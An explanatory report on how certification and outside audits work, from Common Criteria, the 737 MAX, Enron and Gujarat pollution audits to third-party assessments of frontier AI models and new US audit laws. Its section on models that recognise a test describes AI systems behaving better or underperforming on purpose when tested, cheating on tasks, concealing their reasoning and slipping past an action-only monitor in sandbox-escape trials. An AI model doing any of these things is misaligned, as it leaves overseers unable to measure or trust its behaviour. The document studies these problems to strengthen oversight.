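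## What does a certification body do, and why do certificates fail?

If Larkfield has Heron certified instead of publishing its design, everyone else has to rely on the certification body's judgment. How reliable that judgment is depends on who wrote the standard, who pays for the examination, what the examiners look at, and what happens when the product changes.

### The chain behind a certificate

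According to the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, American safety standards usually start as practices that an industry's specialists have informally agreed on, and lawmakers later adopt some of the finished standards. The European Union often passes a general law first, as it did with the AI Act, and standards organisations then fill in the details. Both processes are slow, and reading a finished standard can cost hundreds of dollars. A commenter on the essay, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, added that standards rarely influence the leading developers because they mostly spread practices that those developers already follow. This seriously limits their usefulness for frontier AI, where the newest dangers appear in the leading developers' systems.

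Makers of smart cards, firewalls and similar products use an international standard called the Common Criteria (2022). In Germany, for example, the manufacturer chooses and pays a laboratory approved by the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The manufacturer also writes the claims that the laboratory checks the product against, in a document called a security target. This lists the threats that the product should resist and the features that protect it. The BSI then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

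A certificate covers one version of the product and normally counts as current for five years. After a small change, the manufacturer can describe the change to the agency and ask it to extend the certificate without a new evaluation, but a large change requires one. If somebody discovers an attack, the agency can withdraw the certificate, but people will still be carrying the devices already sold.

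### Reading documents and attacking the product

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that evaluators examined a product's security features more thoroughly, not that the features are necessarily better.

| Level | What evaluators examine, beyond the level below | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The finished product, its manual and a description of its interfaces | None specified; evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses |
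| EAL2 | A basic design and the maker's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design and the controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Part of the implementation, such as source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | A more precise, semi-formal description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of some of the security rules | High |
| EAL7 | A formal description of the design, and a repeat of every test the maker ran | High |

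Evaluators can complete an EAL1 evaluation cheaply and without the maker's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level a company can afford to reach with a product it has already designed. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few narrow security functions, for the same reason that people can write complete specifications only for simple properties.

Much of an evaluator's work is checking documents, for instance to see whether the maker's tests cover every security function in the design. The evaluator also attacks the product. A higher EAL doesn't always mean tougher attack testing. Evaluators check more documents at EAL3 than at EAL2, and more at EAL7 than at EAL6, but the attacker they assume is no stronger. A manufacturer can also add the toughest grade of attack testing to an EAL4 evaluation, but a buyer who sees only "EAL4" on the box can't tell whether it did. For a claim like Larkfield's,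 which is about attackers, the grade of attack testing would be more useful than the EAL.

Even the toughest grade of attack testing can miss a flaw for years. In 2024, researchers found a weakness in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips are used in many products, including YubiKeys, which are small devices for logging in to websites. To sign a message, the chip does a calculation with a new secret number. The time this took varied slightly with the number, so someone who held the device and measured its electromagnetic signals could work out the number, and from that the permanent key. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time the chips and their software had passed about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades of attack testing,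 and agencies had extended just under 30 certificates.

If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2 per cent (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). So either each evaluation's chance was far below 5 per cent or the evaluations were far from independent, perhaps because laboratories used similar methods and relied on earlier results. The attack requires physical possession of the device, so most users were in little danger, but people buy such chips because they are supposed to resist an attacker who has the device.

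### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Two sensors measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS used only one of them. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to bring it back up.

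The FAA first certified a 737 in 1967, and Boeing presented the MAX as a new version of the same aircraft. Under the rule for changed products, a manufacturer mainly has to show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, are safe. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, as Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*. Boeing did not list MCAS among them. In 2013, its employees had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and wrote in the minutes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published these minutes in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

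Boeing also did most of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87 per cent of the MAX's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA office that supervised this work had 47 staff, while Boeing's internal certification organisation had 1,500. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

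Some of these employees noticed the right problems. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, which is what happened in both crashes. The House Committee found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee also found no sign that the FAA had heard about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to report the test.

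In March 2016, late in the programme, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although Boeing had mentioned it to other FAA staff in briefings that played down its importance, and the FAA's test pilots knew about it by that summer.

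The FAA later invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification with FAA staff who had not worked on it. They reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents when MCAS changed. The FAA therefore relied partly on descriptions of an earlier, milder system.

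The investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had captured its regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate, and said that even extensive delegation can be safe if the authority stays closely involved. Both reports said the FAA had not stayed closely involved. The Review's view seems more plausible, since 47 people could not have repeated the work of 1,500. But the 47 could have examined a few systems closely, if they had been able to tell which ones were dangerous without asking Boeing.

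This happened even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The international team concluded more generally that, as systems become more complex, their makers can comply with every applicable rule and still produce something unsafe.

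The certificate also stayed in force too long. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019. Its staff concluded that Boeing had not supplied enough information for an independent reviewer to fully understand the system, but managers were still reviewing their report when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. NBC Bay Area reported that the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

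Fixing the certification process has taken longer. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure during the aircraft's recertification. In June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open, including one to update the rule for changed products.

### Enron

Boeing's authorised employees worked for the company they were checking. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was a separate firm and one of the world's five largest accounting firms, but it depended on Enron's money.

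Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Under the rules then, a company could leave such a partnership out if outsiders controlled it and had contributed at least 3 per cent of its capital. Some of Enron's partnerships did not meet this test, and Enron's chief financial officer ran others. The company's auditor, Andersen, still approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy a month later.

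In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so in some cases it was reviewing its own work. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron as a client but kept it, noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

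Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves. The act created a non-profit oversight board that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Independent members of the company's board, instead of its managers, now had to hire the auditor.

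The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former heads of the US financial regulator had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, and that Congress did not do so. They also cite a study of credit ratings, where the same conflict of interest exists. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

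### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested how changing who pays auditors affects their reports, using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, a stricter limit than the Sarbanes–Oxley rule, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

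Auditors, plants and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples would have cost as much as 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

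- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

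Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution limit, and many of these were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely, which reduced the share to about 6 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform probably did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

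A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator punished them most severely.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Plants can still bribe better-paid auditors if nobody checks their work. Even with checks, auditors can win business through a reputation for leniency if plants choose who audits them. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking samples. The researchers also warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries. Pollution is unusually easy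 to check because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment.

### What an AI certificate covers

AI companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. The company seeking certification chooses and pays an accredited certifier, which reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

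If Larkfield applied, the auditor would ask whether it has a policy on AI, whether named people are responsible for it, whether they have assessed the risks and the effects on the public, and whether managers act on what they learn. But Larkfield decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. If its written limit allowed Heron to break into the simulated grid in one attempt out of ten, and it followed its procedures faithfully, it could receive the certificate even if Heron broke in ten times as often as its public safety claim allows.

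The earlier failures suggest six conditions for a trustworthy certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meets few of them when used as evidence that a model is safe.

| Condition | Failure that suggests it | Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The standard sets a limit on a named harm | The FAA and Boeing followed the process and the MAX was still unsafe | No, the company sets its own limits |
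| The certifier decides what needs close examination | The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes | Partly; the company sets the scope, and the auditor chooses samples within it |
| Somebody skilled attacks the current version | Documents described an earlier MCAS | No |
| The client cannot choose or dismiss the examiner | Andersen kept Enron happy, and Gujarat's plants shopped for lenient auditors | No |
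| Somebody independent repeats part of the work | False readings in Gujarat went unnoticed | Partly; accreditation bodies review files and observe some audits |
| The certificate lapses after a major change or a serious accident | The MAX kept flying after the first crash | Partly; there are yearly checks, but a new model does not automatically end it |

The certificate still has some value, because an auditor who samples Larkfield's records might discover that nobody reads its incident reports, or that its risk assessment describes last year's model. The second problem resembles what went wrong with MCAS.

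Certifiers could do more with the parts of an AI system that resemble ordinary security products. A laboratory could use the Common Criteria to evaluate the chip that protects the encryption keys for Heron's weights, because the chip stays the same and its maker can specify what it should do. A certificate for Heron itself could state the result of a laboratory's 300 attempts on the simulated grid. Like Larkfield's own claim, it could lapse when the model or the filter changed.

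A regulator could assign the laboratory and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute, as in Gujarat. Rechecking would be harder, because if a second laboratory breaks into the grid where the first one failed, the first may have been lazy or the second may have had a cleverer tester. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman that would help, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The regulator could have Larkfield weaken the filter in some of the test copies without telling the laboratory which ones. If the laboratory reported no difference between the copies, its 300 failed attempts would be very weak evidence that the filter works.

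## What have outside assessors of frontier AI been able to check?

No authorised body certifies frontier models as safe. Developers let a few outside assessors test a model before its release or review the developer's own risk report. METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, publishes detailed accounts of such work. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

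These checks depend on developers' consent, and the British institute can test only the models that companies agree to hand over. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute that September. The institute later tested a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. On 3 December the British government told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026).

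### Access and vetoes

The shortest assessments take place just before a release. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not find one because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

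As models become too capable for existing tests to measure, assessors depend more on what the company tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days and could read the model's visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. METR did both assessments without pay, and Anthropic could edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

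Other assessments start from the developer's own written case. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and agreed that two of the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

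For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might intentionally cause harm there. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

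Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence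 METR found most informative.

The terms of access are still changing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Akinai (2026), a Japanese journalist, reports that the team has six members, who can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Also in October, METR reported that two researchers with deep access had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and had found gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

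### One review from start to finish

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's newest models. In one section, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR spent about seven weeks reviewing that section.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for all other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low in all of them. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to show whether the model could do the job, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer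 at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document containing the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. The team graded the information and reasoning Anthropic provided for each major claim, and separately recorded whether it agreed with the claim. The table gives four of the grades from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

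| Anthropic's claim | Grade for the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not close to doing so | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

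Most of METR's criticism concerned the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so 16 employees who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given Anthropic the result it reported. Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, which may have pushed people towards reassuring ones. The questionnaire also described the relevant abilities as ones "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

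Even a better survey would have left part of the argument unsupported. METR pointed out that AI might run all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR also found that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not given a usable answer. METR therefore wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the error.

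METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6, rather than on Anthropic's evidence. In those months, no one had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it.

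The months of public use are sound evidence about Opus 4.6, but that evidence did not exist before the release. For a high-stakes design, a reviewer would have had to decide without it. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

### Confirming, testing and helping

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, sorts outside assessments by their purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three:

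- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may repeat its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report mostly did the last two.
- **Robustness** means testing the same claim with methods that the assessor chooses, including attacks on the safeguards. METR's 38 software tasks are an example.
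- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance to design a test in a specialised field.

Repeating a test and reviewing its method catch different mistakes. If an assessor repeated Larkfield's 300 attempts on the simulated power grid, it might find that Larkfield had scored some of them wrongly. Repeating them would not show that the simulated grid was much harder to break into than a real one, but a review of the method might. Repeating a test exactly is also difficult, because the assessor needs the original instructions and nearly the same version of the model, and models behave differently from one run to the next.

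Supplementation is useful, but the Forum acknowledges that it is less about evaluating safety claims. A company that hires biologists to write its test questions can truthfully report that outsiders took part, even if none of them judged its conclusion. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know what the outsiders did, not only who they were.

### Does the company follow its own rules?

Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company has kept to its framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this and also to compare the company's conduct with the law and good industry practice. The auditors would read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of staff concerns, and would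 interview people in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice.

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires a senior manager to approve the results of the grid test before each release. An auditor can verify this by comparing the approval and release dates. But as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Larkfield writes the rules, so it could fully comply with a lax framework.

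Even a clear rule may be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Compliance reviews can cover parts of a company that tests of a single model miss. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system may still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, Larkfield might guard the public version of Heron while its engineers use an internal version with no filter and much wider permissions. It might loosen the filter a week after the audit. Or it might protect the customers' interface but store the model's weights on a poorly secured server.

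### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels it meets. The cost estimates in the table are theirs, and they call them very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they still have to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for weeks or a few months, through an API, with some internal documents and interviews | That most of the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
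| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with partial access to model internals, internal records and staff across departments | That the samples they check are representative and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
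| AAL-4, very high | All of this continuously, plus the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | That nobody is using a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It gives some confidence, for a short time, that nothing is obviously wrong with one system. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, so they can detect carelessness and selective reporting. An AAL-2 auditor might well notice if Larkfield left 40 of its 340 test attempts out of its report, which an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss.

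Neither of these levels is designed to catch deliberate deception by a company. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on common safety standards.

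The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 its authors expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if investment began soon. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resemble AAL-2 in length and in access to staff and records, but dealt with the speed of research rather than the company's safety as a whole. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more auditing, though the paper states openly how little an AAL-1 audit can detect.

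Brundage and colleagues also reviewed the assessments that existed at the end of 2025. Most assessors had only the access that any customer gets. They tested models but seldom looked at safeguards, management or safety culture. They usually examined a system once, and companies then updated it without inviting them back. Contracts were confidential, and published reports often left out the methods and sometimes even the assessor's name. METR's work in 2026 improved on several of these points, especially access and openness about the terms. But participation is still voluntary, and assessors rely on the companies' goodwill.

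### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is the hardest technical problem, and deeper access to a company does not solve it. Such a model might behave better during the test, or it might fail on purpose to hide an ability. All 300 failed attempts on Larkfield's grid could therefore be consistent with a model that can break in.

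The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This leaves assessors with very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, though it doesn't prove that suspicion changed its behaviour. At that rate, the model would not suspect a test in only 40 of 1,000 runs. If it behaved well in all 1,000, and suspicion made no difference, assessors could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3 per cent of cases. If they could count only the 40, the limit would be about 7 per cent. Even that may be too optimistic, because a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

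According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, Apollo Research found no clear signs of serious misalignment but saw so much evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it was being tested) that it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much either way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

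Assessors have so far relied heavily on reading a model's reasoning. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating on the tasks. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the reasoning and the test results were not misleading.

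This method is becoming less reliable. The British institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Assessors might detect a model's unstated suspicion by inspecting its internals, but few have had that access.

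### False comfort

If assessors can establish so little, their work might make people feel safer than they should. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to do well on benchmarks. She still thinks outside groups have a valuable role, but a phrase such as "independently audited" suggests that they have an established method, as accountants do, when they do not yet have one.

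In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed with the company's conclusions but found the evidence inadequate. A company could truthfully announce the agreement and omit the criticism, which could reassure readers more than the review justifies. Stating the assurance level would help a little, since readers could at least look up what an AAL-1 audit cannot detect.

Assessors have corrected companies' accounts in ways that nobody without their access could have, which is the best reply to the objection. METR, for example, found the missing survey answer. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more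 likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Without METR, the public would have had only the more reassuring statement. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This reply is convincing where assessors publish their reasons, as METR did for Opus 4.6, because readers can then see how far the agreement goes. It is much weaker where the company has redacted the evidence. In November 2026 Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the speed of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted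 that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but not a reason to withhold it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

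## What do laws and public commitments require of outside auditors?

METR and the British institute can examine only what companies agree to show them. Lawmakers have started to change this, but as of December 2026 no American law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in 2028. Congress has a stricter bill before it, and California has passed rules for auditors. The European Union combines a law with a voluntary code, and six companies have made promises to the White House.

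### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already required large developers to report on safety, but Illinois went further by requiring an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

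From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety but does not need a licence. The company never has to change auditors.

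The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The company has to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

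The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be a kind the act lists, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from control. The act specifies the harm a safety claim covers, but it doesn't limit how likely that harm may be and leaves each company to choose the limit.

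Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, without redactions. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises without taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will have trouble comparing hundreds of test logs with a published summary. The act also doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model.

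Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the redacted copy too. The act gives them no express right to see the full report, so they might have to ask the company for it, as Byrne had to ask Anthropic for the full METR report.

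An auditor in Illinois cannot stop a release, and a company does not break the law merely by receiving a critical report. The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity might well cost more. The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less, because writing a lax framework is mostly legal. But companies must publish a justification for any significant change to a framework, which should make it harder to weaken one quietly.

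### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. The first, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the tests and methods they propose to use. They may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided it does not depend on the result. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

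No company has to hire an IVO, but developers have some reason to pay for an audit. If somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, a court may consider an audit that followed the standards the state has identified, although the audit does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill were much more ambitious. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 version would have had private bodies certify developers and withdraw certification from models that fell short. A later version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish its own standards for assessing AI. The enacted law includes neither plan. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven senators voting against the bill in January and none against the final version in August. A bill that requires nothing of developers is easier to support,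 though other changes may also have helped.

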